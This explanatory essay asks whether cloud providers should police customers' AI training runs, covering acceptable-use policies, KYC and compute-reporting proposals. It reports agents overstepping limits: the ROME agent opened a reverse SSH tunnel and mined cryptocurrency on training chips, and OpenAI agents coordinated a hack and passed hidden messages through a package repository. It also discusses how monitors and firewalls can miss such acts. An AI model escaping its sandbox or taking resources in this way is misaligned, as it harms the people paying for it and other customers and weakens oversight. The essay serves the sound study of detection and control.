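# Should cloud providers police dangerous behavior in customers' AI training runs?

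## Cloud computing, agent training and the meaning of policing

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers, storage and networks over the internet. An advanced AI model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the upfront cost of housing them leads many developers to rent rather than build, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a proposal to make cloud providers help enforce AI rules. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, are the largest providers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and usually smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips.

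Spammers, hackers and cryptocurrency miners also use rented machines, so providers watch their networks for signs of abuse. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a cloud firewall gave the developers of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code, their first sign that the agent was acting outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it. Nobody had designed the firewall to detect this. Whether providers should deliberately look for such behavior depends partly on which parts of a rented computer they control.

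### What a customer rents

A rented computer has layers, from the building and hardware at the bottom to the customer's programs at the top. The provider runs the lower layers and the customer runs the rest, but the dividing line varies by product.

The most familiar product is the virtual machine. Virtualization software divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, each with its own "guest" operating system. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) operates everything from the virtualization layer down to the physical security of the site, while the customer manages the guest operating system and the software on it. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

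Customers who want more control can rent a whole physical machine, which Google Cloud and others sell as "bare metal". Managed services leave the customer with less work, because the provider also runs the operating system and the platform on top of it.

| What the customer rents | What the provider runs | What the customer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Building, hardware, surrounding network | Everything from the operating system up |
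| Virtual machine | All of that, plus the virtualization layer | Guest operating system, training software, firewall settings |
| Managed training service | All of that, plus the operating system and training platform | Training code, data, access permissions |

AWS supplies a firewall with each virtual machine, but the customer decides what traffic it lets through. If a developer leaves a port open and an agent finds it, the gap is in the part of the system the customer controls, although the traffic then crosses the provider's network.

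Providers also sell access to finished models that they host themselves. The customer sends in text and gets text back, and the provider can read both. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their definition of a compute provider because the customer doesn't choose what to run on the hardware. These services still matter here because most of the AI terms in current cloud contracts concern them.

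### One step of training a coding agent

Until recently, outsiders could think of a training run as isolated from the internet. The model learned to predict the next word in a huge store of text, which sat on disks near the chips. In March 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggested in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that network traffic alone could distinguish training from everyday use. Computers serving a finished model need a constant flow of internet traffic to reach its users, while training clusters typically read data stored locally.

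Agents get much of their training through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries actions, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. For a coding agent, one step goes roughly like this:

Agent training begins with a task, which developers often build from a real bug report in a public software project. The ROME team packaged each task as a written description, instructions for building the computing environment, and a set of tests that a correct solution should pass. The training system opens a sandbox and sets up the project's code inside it.

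The model then starts working, in a stage called the rollout. It produces a command, perhaps to list the files. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, and the model produces another command. Over many turns, the model may open files, install a missing software package, edit some code, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. The sandbox keeps its state between turns, so a package installed on one turn is still there on later ones.

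When the attempt ends, a program scores it, for instance by the share of tests passed. After many scored attempts, the RL algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the kinds of action that led to high scores more likely. The updated model goes back to the rollout machines and the cycle repeats. No person picks the agent's commands, and a score based on the tests alone doesn't reflect how the agent got them to pass.

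Rollouts account for roughly 70% of the total cost of this kind of training, according to earlier measurements cited in *Let It Flow*, and a single agentic rollout can last hundreds of seconds. Rollouts also run on a large scale. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the sandbox platform that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built for its own models. A single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and one unit of the platform, about 160 computers, serves some three million sandboxes on a typical day.

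Many of those sandboxes need internet access for legitimate reasons. An agent building a software project, for example, has to download the packages the project depends on from public collections. DeepSeek therefore sets network rules for each task. In the sample request from Huang and colleagues, the sandbox may reach PyPI, the main public collection for Python, but not npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Filters on each sandbox reject traffic outside the permitted list. ROME's developers also limited each sandbox's network access, but their agent still produced forbidden traffic.

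So a provider hosting agent training should expect outbound connections from a large, changing set of small machines, most of them harmless. Unlike training in a sealed environment, this produces network traffic that can reveal dangerous behavior, but the volume of ordinary traffic makes that behavior harder to spot.

The connections come from the sandboxes, which do not have to be next to the AI chips. DeepSeek runs its sandboxes on ordinary processors and isolates them from the servers that hold the chips, with one gateway between the two. A customer who copied that layout could rent the chips from one company and the sandbox machines from another. The company renting out the chips would then see none of the agent's connections to the outside world.

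### Three meanings of "dangerous"

People who worry about dangerous training runs have at least three different things in mind, and a provider would need different evidence for each.

An agent may act outside its sandbox. ROME, for example, opened a connection from a rented machine to an outside address, though no task called for it. The customer didn't intend the behavior, may not know about it, and may even be a victim if the agent is using up chips the customer is paying for. The agent can be detected through its conduct, such as unusual connections or hardware use, some of which passes through layers the provider runs.

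A customer might set out to build a harmful model, such as a criminal group that rents a few hundred chips to train a model to write convincing fraud messages. The group's network traffic could look normal, because the harm lies in the training data and in what the group plans to do afterwards. Knowing who the customer is (the aim of know-your-customer rules) would help a provider more here than watching the firewall.

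A lawful run may also yield a dangerous capability. For example, a reputable company might train a coding agent partly on security exercises, as DeepSeek does, and end up with a model good enough at breaking into computers to seriously help attackers. No one has broken a rule, and the agent has not left its sandbox. The provider has nothing suspicious to notice, and the developer may not discover the capability until it tests the model.

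The main subject here is the agent outside its sandbox, whereas much of the earlier writing on cloud providers and AI addressed other dangers. Heim and colleagues concentrate on the most advanced systems and the dangerous capabilities these might develop, and they propose that providers record and verify very large uses of computing power. The size of a run is a reasonable clue to how capable the model will be, but a poor one to whether an agent is probing a neighboring machine, since an agent in a small run can do that too. Arguments for measuring customers' computing power therefore don't by themselves justify watching their agents, and vice versa.

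The three can look alike at first. If a training server starts scanning other computers for open ports, the cause could be an agent outside its sandbox, a customer mounting an attack, or a security exercise whose designers forgot to ask permission. A provider that sees only the traffic may not be able to tell which.

### The rules customers already accept

Cloud contracts normally include an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses and gives the provider the right to investigate and cut off a customer who breaks it. The provider's abuse team applies the policy by handling automatic alerts and outside complaints, contacting the customer and deciding on a sanction.

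The lists are short and general. AWS (2021) forbids customers to use its services "to violate the security, integrity, or availability of any user, network" or computer system. AWS may investigate suspected violations and disable the resources involved. When judging a case, it may consider the customer's policies and processes for preventing violations, which could matter a good deal to a developer with a carefully built sandbox. The policy doesn't mention AI, training or agents.

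The same is true of CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021), although its terms fit an escaping agent surprisingly well. Customers may not connect to any host or network without express permission, probe other systems, or mine cryptocurrency without written consent. CoreWeave can suspend a customer "even if a violation is committed unintentionally or without the Customer's authorization", so a developer could hardly use the model's acting on its own as a defense. Very large AI customers also have acceptable-use policies in their contracts, as in the exhibits to CoreWeave's master agreement with Meta.

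Nebius' *Acceptable Use Policy*, from March 2025, allows suspension without notice for mining, network attacks or unauthorised scanning of internet hosts. It does not mention AI training either. Alibaba Cloud, whose firewall caught ROME, lists malicious mining programs among its *Types of security violations*.

Two of the hyperscalers mention AI, mostly in relation to their own AI products. Microsoft makes customers responsible for any agent they create using its AI services or for use with them. An agent that a customer trains with its own code on a rented Microsoft machine fits more naturally under Microsoft's general ban on trying to gain unauthorised access to any device, account or network.

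The policy that Google Cloud (2026) published on February 9 contained nothing about agents. The current version also covers customers' use of "Agentic AI Services or AI Agents", terms that Google defines in a separate document. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* give Co-Scientist, a research assistant that Google sells, as an example of an "AI Agent" in the defined sense. The addition therefore seems to be a rule for people using Google's agents, and it would be a stretch to apply it to people training their own.

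None of the lists from AWS, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft and Google has a clause about training runs. This may not matter much for an agent that leaves its sandbox, because the clauses forbid conduct such as port scanning whether a person or an agent does it. However, neither CoreWeave nor Nebius promises customers or the public that it will investigate. Both reserve the right to do so and expressly decline any obligation.

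### What policing could include

"Policing" can mean anything from an automatic email to a call to the authorities. Roughly in order of severity, a provider could:

- Send automated alerts. Software matches activity against known signs of abuse and warns the customer, the provider's staff or both.
- Have a person review the case. How far this goes depends on the contract. Nebius may copy the memory of a customer's virtual machines after a violation, which could expose a model in training along with everything else.
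- Impose limits, such as slowing a service down or blocking certain connections. CoreWeave reserves the right to intercept or block a customer's traffic.
- Suspend the customer. Microsoft undertakes to suspend "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and to give reasonable notice unless it thinks the matter urgent. Nebius need not give any.
- Report to a government. CoreWeave may pass on activity that it reasonably suspects is illegal to the police, regulators or "other appropriate third parties".

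Providers already combine some of these on the AI models they host. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page describes automatic classifiers that screen for violations, after which Google may log a customer's prompts to examine a suspicious case. But Google Cloud by default exempts customers with a master agreement from this logging for models outside its "frontier" category. None of this carries over directly to a model that a customer trains on rented machines, because the provider has no stream of prompts to read.

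Heim and colleagues would also have providers act before any alert, by recording how much computing power each customer uses and verifying what customers report about themselves, so that a regulator has information to check. This requires more of a provider than responding to bad traffic, and it would catch different things.

There are four main positions on how much of this providers should take on. Some people want providers to use the abuse detection they already run, and to treat an agent outside its sandbox much as they treat a hacked server. Others want a law that requires providers to identify customers who train large models, keep records and report to a government. Opponents of both would keep providers out of their customers' work, because they think a provider with the power to inspect and shut down training is itself a danger. A fourth group would leave detection to the developers,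 who can read the agent's commands, while a provider sees only the traffic.

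## The case for using existing abuse detection

Using providers' existing abuse detection is the least demanding of the four positions. A provider could catch some of what an escaped agent does, such as scanning neighboring machines or running a mining program, without reading a customer's training code or waiting for a new law. Most of the evidence that this can work comes from one incident, which the ROME team described in about a page of a long technical paper.

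### How the ROME team found out

*Let It Flow* describes an urgent early-morning meeting that its team held because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts concerned attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others concerned traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training curves, the graphs that developers use to follow a model's progress, had not warned the team of any trouble.

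They first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured rules for outbound traffic or a break-in by an outsider. Both are common, and an intruder who takes over a powerful server may well use it for mining. But the violations recurred intermittently over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

The team compared the firewall's timestamps for the violations with their own records, including the RL traces, which log what the agent does in each attempt at a task. The strange traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team then read the model's logs for those attempts and saw the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

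In the most striking case, the agent had used a reverse SSH tunnel to connect to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets someone at the far end reach back into the machine, and filters on incoming traffic don't stop it because the connection starts from the inside. The agent had also used some of the chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any task prompt or needed for the tasks.

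The team responded by changing the model's training data. They pooled the logs from the whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behavior into categories. They gathered example scenarios, some bought and some synthetic, and built a system that planted traps in otherwise normal tasks. In a code-editing task, it might nudge the agent toward changing protected system files as a shortcut. For later training, they produced "golden" trajectories, which are records of an agent doing such tasks without the security problems. In their account of the incident, they don't mention changing the sandbox's network rules or say whether the alerts stopped.

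### What the press added

The paper came out in December 2025, but the passage got little attention until Alexander Long, head of the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X in March 2026, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). The news stories that followed contained several errors, some of which make the alarm look more effective than it was.

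Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes ROME's activity stopping after alarms went off, but in the paper the violations recur over several runs. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the researchers put tighter restrictions on the model, but the changes they describe were to its training data. The headline also exaggerates, since the team never described the model copying itself to another machine. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that the behavior hadn't appeared during training, when in fact it had, but the training curves didn't reveal it.

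News reports also added claims about why the agent acted as it did. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The team only called the actions "instrumental side effects" of RL, which could mean little more than that they happened along the way. Heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reported that the team had ruled out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. But the team wrote only that the task prompts hadn't asked for tunneling or mining, so instructions could still have been hidden elsewhere, such as in downloaded code.

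The least reliable version is SC Media's *The ROME Incident*, a column by Shira Shamban, an executive at the security company CYE. Shamban dates the alerts to March 3–7, 2026, about three months after the paper appeared. Shamban also writes that ROME spent money from corporate wallets, disguised its mining programs under an innocent name and diverted computing time worth tens of thousands of dollars, but none of this is in the team's account of the incident.

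### Was it the agent?

Even without the embellishments, readers have only the team's word for what caused the alerts, because its account includes no extracts from the logs. Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed other explanations under a post called *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a title several of them thought was unjustified. They suggested that an outsider might have hijacked the agent with a prompt injection, an employee might have used the model to mine cryptocurrency on the side, or the team might have made the story up. One commenter couldn't imagine competent researchers reading the logs and missing an employee's mining code, but another was certain they could.

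In a separate LessWrong thread, *sfv's Shortform*, a commenter suggested a better alternative explanation, that the agent had installed a malicious software package, which could have carried both the miner and the tunnel. The commenter pointed out that a tunnel into Alibaba Cloud would be very useful to an attacker trying to get in, but almost useless to an agent already inside. The paper's evidence doesn't rule out a malicious package, because the traffic would still coincide with the agent's tool calls, and the step that "led to" it would still appear in the logs as the agent's. Someone would have to publish the actual commands to settle the matter.

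The paper also leaves unclear which model was responsible. The passage appears in the part about preparing data, much of which the team collected by running several other models on the tasks so that ROME could learn from their attempts. One LessWrong commenter suspected one of these "teacher" models. But the team blamed RL and matched the firewall's timestamps with RL traces, which points to the model in training. Another commenter reported that an employee of Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had run the paper through its detector, which flagged this passage as AI-written but not most of the rest. Even if the detector was right, an AI-written passage can describe a real incident, though the use of AI might explain some of the loose wording.

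The closest thing to a reply is a post from an X account called FutureLab2025, which a commenter quoted and attributed to Alibaba. According to the post, a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server departed from its task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that it would have something suspicious to find. The post added that safety monitoring caught this immediately and that everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox.

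It's unclear whether the account speaks for Alibaba, and its story doesn't fit well with the paper. A simulated miner in a sealed sandbox wouldn't open a connection to an outside address. The word "immediately" is also hard to reconcile with the team first suspecting a break-in and then seeing the violations recur. The post might describe only one of several episodes. If it describes the whole incident correctly, the firewall's alert was close to a false alarm.

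In every other version, the firewall's alert was correct, because rented machines were doing something the customer hadn't approved and would want to know about, whether the cause was the agent, a bad package, a hijacker or an employee. A strength of abuse detection is that it works without knowing why a machine is misbehaving. For the same reason, ROME is weaker evidence than it first appears for the more ambitious claim that these tools can find agents that go wrong on their own.

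### Why an outside alarm might help

Monitoring is more reliable when the system being monitored can't tamper with it. Haldar made this point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face (METR, 2026). He argued that a process that takes actions should not be able to rewrite the record of them, and that basic monitoring of the sandboxes' network traffic should come before any cleverer explanation in terms of alignment. Haldar was discussing the developer's own monitoring, but an agent that takes over a training server could perhaps alter that server's logs, and it would have a much harder time altering records on the cloud provider's network equipment.

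Tools that record an agent's behavior can also miss things even when no one tampers with them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a check in which someone promises in advance which outside machines an agent will contact, and software compares that promise with what the agent's tools recorded. In the ROME case, this check could have flagged the tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination. If the agent had opened it from inside a shell command (a line of text passed straight to the operating system), the check would have found nothing, and it could have missed the mining in the same way. A network firewall can detect the connection regardless of how the agent opened it.

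Grith goes further in *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, promising that "enforcement below the agent" would catch everything ROME did. Grith sells such enforcement, and its list of ROME's actions includes getting into billing accounts, which the paper on ROME doesn't mention. Its enforcement works on system calls, the requests that a program makes to its operating system. The customer controls the operating system on a rented virtual machine, so this kind of monitor is independent of the agent but not of the developer.

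ROME supports only one of these two sorts of independence. It suggests that an alarm outside the agent's own software can detect what the training team has overlooked. It provides no evidence about a developer who would rather not know, or who knows and keeps quiet, because the ROME team investigated the alerts and published the result.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) call for monitoring that is independent of developers. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, mostly after deployment. They rate unexpected connections to the outside among the most valuable traces. They think investigators who rely on public information would have little chance of seeing these connections, but someone with a regulator's access would have a high chance. They also observe that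 the companies able to see such traces, including cloud providers, aren't the ones looking for AI safety problems. They propose that infrastructure companies share data with independent monitors. A provider acting alone on its own alerts would be a smaller step in the same direction.

### What providers already have

Many of the tools for this smaller step already exist. Alibaba Cloud sells Security Center, which is separate from the firewall in the ROME story. Alibaba Cloud says in its documentation that the product notifies customers when it detects a mining program, access to a malicious domain, or contact with a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their computing power. According to the company's *CWPP security alerts*, Security Center uses more than 380 threat-detection models and grades its alerts by severity. Providers can use such tools without defining a dangerous AI system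 or setting a threshold for which training runs count.

Using existing abuse detection also avoids some of the objections to more ambitious schemes. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that automated monitoring of what cloud customers do with AI would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required, even with techniques that protect privacy. Providers already run alerts for cryptocurrency mining and port scanning at scale, under contracts that forbid both. But the same doubts would apply if providers went beyond familiar signs of abuse, for example by reading training data to judge what a model might become.

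Perhaps the most persuasive argument is that a provider can send the same automatic alert to small customers as to large ones. A leading AI company can pay people to watch its agents. A university group that rents a few dozen chips for a month probably can't, yet it can download an open model and train it with the same methods.

However, someone still has to understand the alert. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to check whether activity it grades "suspicious" was a scheduled operation, and either add it to a list of permitted behavior or treat it as urgent. The ROME team misdiagnosed the problem at first, despite having detailed records. A small group without those records might wipe the server, change the passwords and start the same training run again.

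Providers have good reasons to stop some of this behavior and weaker reasons to stop the rest. An agent that scans or attacks other machines can hurt the provider's other customers and its reputation. Providers have less reason to stop cryptocurrency mining when the customer pays the bill, as in ROME's case, because they collect the same rent whether the chips are mining or training a model. Alibaba Cloud may have had an extra reason to look for mining, because China has cracked down on it since 2021. A commenter in sfv's thread who had looked through Chinese legal sources found that companies caught mining could lose their business permits. Providers in other countries might watch for it less closely.

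### How far one incident goes

A managed firewall is a security product that a provider runs on a customer's behalf. In the ROME case, it alerted the customer, who then investigated. The account doesn't mention Alibaba Cloud's abuse team, so there is no report of it questioning the developers, limiting their traffic or suspending them. The incident therefore shows that a provider's product can help a willing customer, but it isn't an example of a provider policing an unwilling one. A customer who had never turned on such a product might not have been alerted.

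The developers also belonged to Alibaba's own research effort. An alert about a colleague's servers may get a quicker and franker response than one about a stranger's, though the paper doesn't describe how the alert reached the team. An outside customer might reasonably worry about telling its provider that its agent had been mining on the provider's machines, because the contract probably allows the provider to cut the customer off.

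The firewall recognised mining and network probing, which are what ordinary intruders do, and security companies have had years to learn the signs. The team didn't list the tunnel among the firewall's alerts, so they may have found it only when they read the logs. An agent that acted less like an intruder could go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents, for example, passed messages to one another through a package repository that they had permission to use, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that a list of allowed destinations would not have identified this.

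Nobody can calculate a success rate from ROME either, because any incidents the firewall missed would appear in the paper only if something else had caught them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, which seems right. RAND also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. ROME's team did get a warning, but the violations recurred before the team understood it.

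The firewall probably helped the diagnosis most by providing the times of the alerts. The agent's commands were already in the team's logs, and the team could use those times to find them. A provider could give any customer the same help by sending exact times with each alert and asking whether an agent was running code then. This would improve on Alibaba Cloud's present advice for suspicious alerts. An agent's unauthorised commands aren't scheduled, so a customer who checks only for scheduled operations will tend to conclude that someone has broken in, as the ROME team did.

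## The case for a legal duty to identify, record and report

A cloud provider that notices something odd in a customer's training run can usually decide whether to investigate. Supporters of a legal duty think this gives providers too much discretion, and they want the law to require providers to check customers' identities, keep records and report to the government.

Most of these proposals are older than the ROME incident. They were motivated by concerns about dangerous capabilities and about foreign militaries renting chips they couldn't legally buy.

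### Borrowing from the banks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. American banks must verify who their customers are, find out who really owns a corporate customer, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power.

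Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim thought a blanket ban would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting over selling, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

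Their scheme would apply only to customers who use more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Providers bill for each chip by the hour, so they can estimate a customer's total by multiplying chip-hours by chip speed, without reading any code or data. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of about the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. At the time, only a handful of models would have reached it.

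The provider would keep a running total for each large customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The checks could cover the company's registration, its directors, and the names, birth dates and nationalities of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The customer would also say in general terms what the computing was for. If a company said it was running a finished model but its usage looked more like training, the provider would have reason to ask questions.

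Providers would have to report some customers to the government. Possible warning signs include being on the Entity List (the US government's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions), having strong links to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, and requesting far more computing power than the leading models of the day needed.

Microsoft had already proposed a similar principle in its May 2023 paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It was called KY3C, short for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. For sensitive uses of powerful models, the "customers" part would require whichever company dealt directly with the customer to know who that customer was. Microsoft put more weight on the use of finished models than Egan and Heim did, but they took its support as a sign of goodwill in the industry.

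The history of banking is a good argument for a law with penalties over a voluntary code. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

But bank customers learned to split large transactions into pieces below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring, and an AI developer could likewise divide its computing among several providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information so they can spot this, but note that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell one another.

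Banking is also an expensive precedent. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. That figure is probably a poor guide to the cost of cloud KYC, at least while the threshold is high, because banks have to check millions of ordinary people, while a cloud provider would have to check a few companies that its sales staff already negotiate with.

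### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues included KYC in a wider scheme that would give providers four roles. The table shows how practical they judged each role to be in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | How practical in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers |
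| Record keeper | Keeps information about customers and the computing power they use | Very practical, since providers already collect most of it |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, and the type and size of their work | Probably practical for those checks, but not for details of the customer's code or training data |
| Enforcer | Restricts or ends access for customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not possible for one particular model without seeing code or data |

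Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a threshold. A developer rents enough chips for such a run but tells the provider that it is training several smaller models. The provider can check this claim against its records of how many chips the developer had and for how long. If the two don't match, the provider can ask for an explanation and refer the case to the regulator. It can also withhold the chips until the developer has notified the government.

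Heim and colleagues argue for involving providers mainly because developers otherwise report on themselves. Their example is Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required American developers to report very large training runs but included no method for checking the reports. A regulator could compare a developer's report with the provider's billing records. Each provider also serves many developers, so a regulator would have fewer companies to deal with.

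The order set its threshold for a reportable training run at 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that this would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. The order also required anyone with a computing cluster (a group of linked machines) to report its existence and location if it was capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and joined by a fast enough network. A cluster at that threshold, running perfectly, could complete 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

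Providers could count operations in two ways. The simpler is to multiply the chips' maximum speed by the hours rented, then adjust for the share of that speed that customers typically achieve. The other is to measure the chips' activity, for instance from counters on the chips or from their power consumption. Both give an upper limit for any single training run, because a customer may also use the chips for experiments or for serving a finished model. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the computation of the final run. A customer's total could therefore pass the threshold even if no single run did, and the provider would have to ask how the customer had used the chips.

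A compute threshold is crude, but providers can measure it easily, developers can predict whether they will cross it, and it exempts the great majority of customers. The link between computation and danger changes over time, however, as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so both papers recommend revising the threshold regularly. Heim and colleagues also suggest considering other clues, such as the type of training data or how much access a model has to the internet.

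### What the US rule would have required

The most detailed official version of these ideas is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024 to carry out two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers because hackers were renting American servers, using them in attacks and quickly moving on to new ones. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report on AI training.

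The rule would apply to every American company that sells infrastructure as a service, including resellers, but not to the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The bureau's broad definition of the service covers virtual machines, whole physical machines, managed services and free trials. The bureau estimated that the rule would affect from 25 companies, counting only the main providers, to 1,837, if every American telecommunications reseller also resells cloud services.

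Each provider would need a written program for identifying customers. The provider would collect every new customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would then have to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but not those of Americans. Providers could choose their own methods, as long as these led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The bureau decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought doing so would be too burdensome.

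If a provider couldn't verify a customer, it might refuse to open the account, or watch the account more closely while it kept trying. It would keep its records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Every year it would certify to the Commerce Department that its program was up to date and disclose how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would need programs that met the same standard. A provider that received evidence that a reseller was not running one would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

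The duty to report AI training covered only foreign customers training large models that could help with malicious activity online, such as finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people or remotely controlling hacked machines. It applied only if the provider knew that its dealings with the customer could allow the customer to train such a model. "Knowledge" included being aware that this was highly probable, and the bureau could infer knowledge from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts.

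The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) gives the deadline for a report as 15 calendar days. As drafted, the report would consist of the customer's identifying and payment details and the fact that a training run existed. It would not cover how the developer confined its agents or what those agents had done, though the bureau asked for suggestions about what else to include.

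The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which is broad enough to include reinforcement learning (RL). However, the bureau left the technical conditions for a "large" model to later announcements, and suggested that they might include the amount of computation used in pre-training, the text-prediction stage that comes before RL. On that basis, a short RL run on a very large model might require a report even if a much larger run on a modest model did not.

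A provider would violate the rule by failing to set up an identification program or failing to report a training run that it knew or should have known about. The bureau expected criminal penalties mainly for deliberate violations and civil ones for mistakes. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, another law firm's summary, puts the maximum prison term at 20 years.

Separately, the Commerce Secretary could restrict or ban cloud accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers from a particular country, after finding a pattern of malicious use. Heim and colleagues point out that this power applied only after misuse had occurred. The rule did not let the government make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and it gave providers no enforcement role over American developers.

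### Cost, scope and vagueness

Companies had raised many of their objections before the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule. The bureau received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021, before AI training was part of the plan. Most of the comments that discussed costs predicted they would be substantial. The bureau accepted that at least some providers would have new costs, and tried to limit them by letting each company design its own program and by allowing American resellers to adopt their supplier's. It also expected to give companies up to a year to comply.

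The bureau also offered an exemption from the identity checks. A provider could apply for it by showing that it followed good security practices for deterring abuse, and the bureau suggested better logging of network events as one possible example. The bureau thus treated monitoring as a partial substitute for identity checks, at least against hackers. The exemption would not have covered the reports on AI training.

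Some commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because experienced criminals know how to get past them. This objection is stronger against checking every foreign customer than against checking a few very large ones. A hacker needs only a cheap server and a convincing false name, but a company that wants tens of thousands of chips usually has to negotiate a contract. Egan and Heim still expect serious attempts at concealment, for instance through shell companies. They suggest that government investigators could make their own spot checks, since there would be few customers to examine.

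The rule's breadth also drew criticism. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the US president, argued in a 2023 report that verifying all foreign customers would do little against cyber threats, raise privacy problems and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues cite the report and answer that their own scheme would avoid much of the burden because it would cover only the few customers capable of training the most advanced models.

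Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition of a reportable model was so vague that it could cover any sufficiently large model unless the government added narrow technical limits. The bureau had promised to publish such limits and invited comments on them. That was a reasonable approach to a fast-changing technology, but it left providers to comment on a duty without knowing how often it would apply. A fixed threshold, set in computing operations, would have solved the problem, but customers would also have known exactly how much computing they could use without a report.

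### After the AI order

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, which underlies the basic identity checks.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025 and still contained the section on AI training. Revoking an order doesn't automatically withdraw a rule proposed under it. But the department would probably need a new order or other legal authority to make the AI reports compulsory. The identity checks have a firmer legal basis, so a final rule could in principle include them and drop everything about training.

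Export controls became another route to customer checks. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a company might need a licence if it knew a cloud provider would use advanced chips to train models for Chinese military-intelligence purposes or for weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the bureau allowed case-by-case licences for selling some advanced chips to China, on conditions that included screening customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. That month the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control the remote use of chips much as it controls their export. The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

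These measures address the gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023. But they depend on the customer's nationality and purposes, so they would have little effect on an American startup with a badly confined agent.

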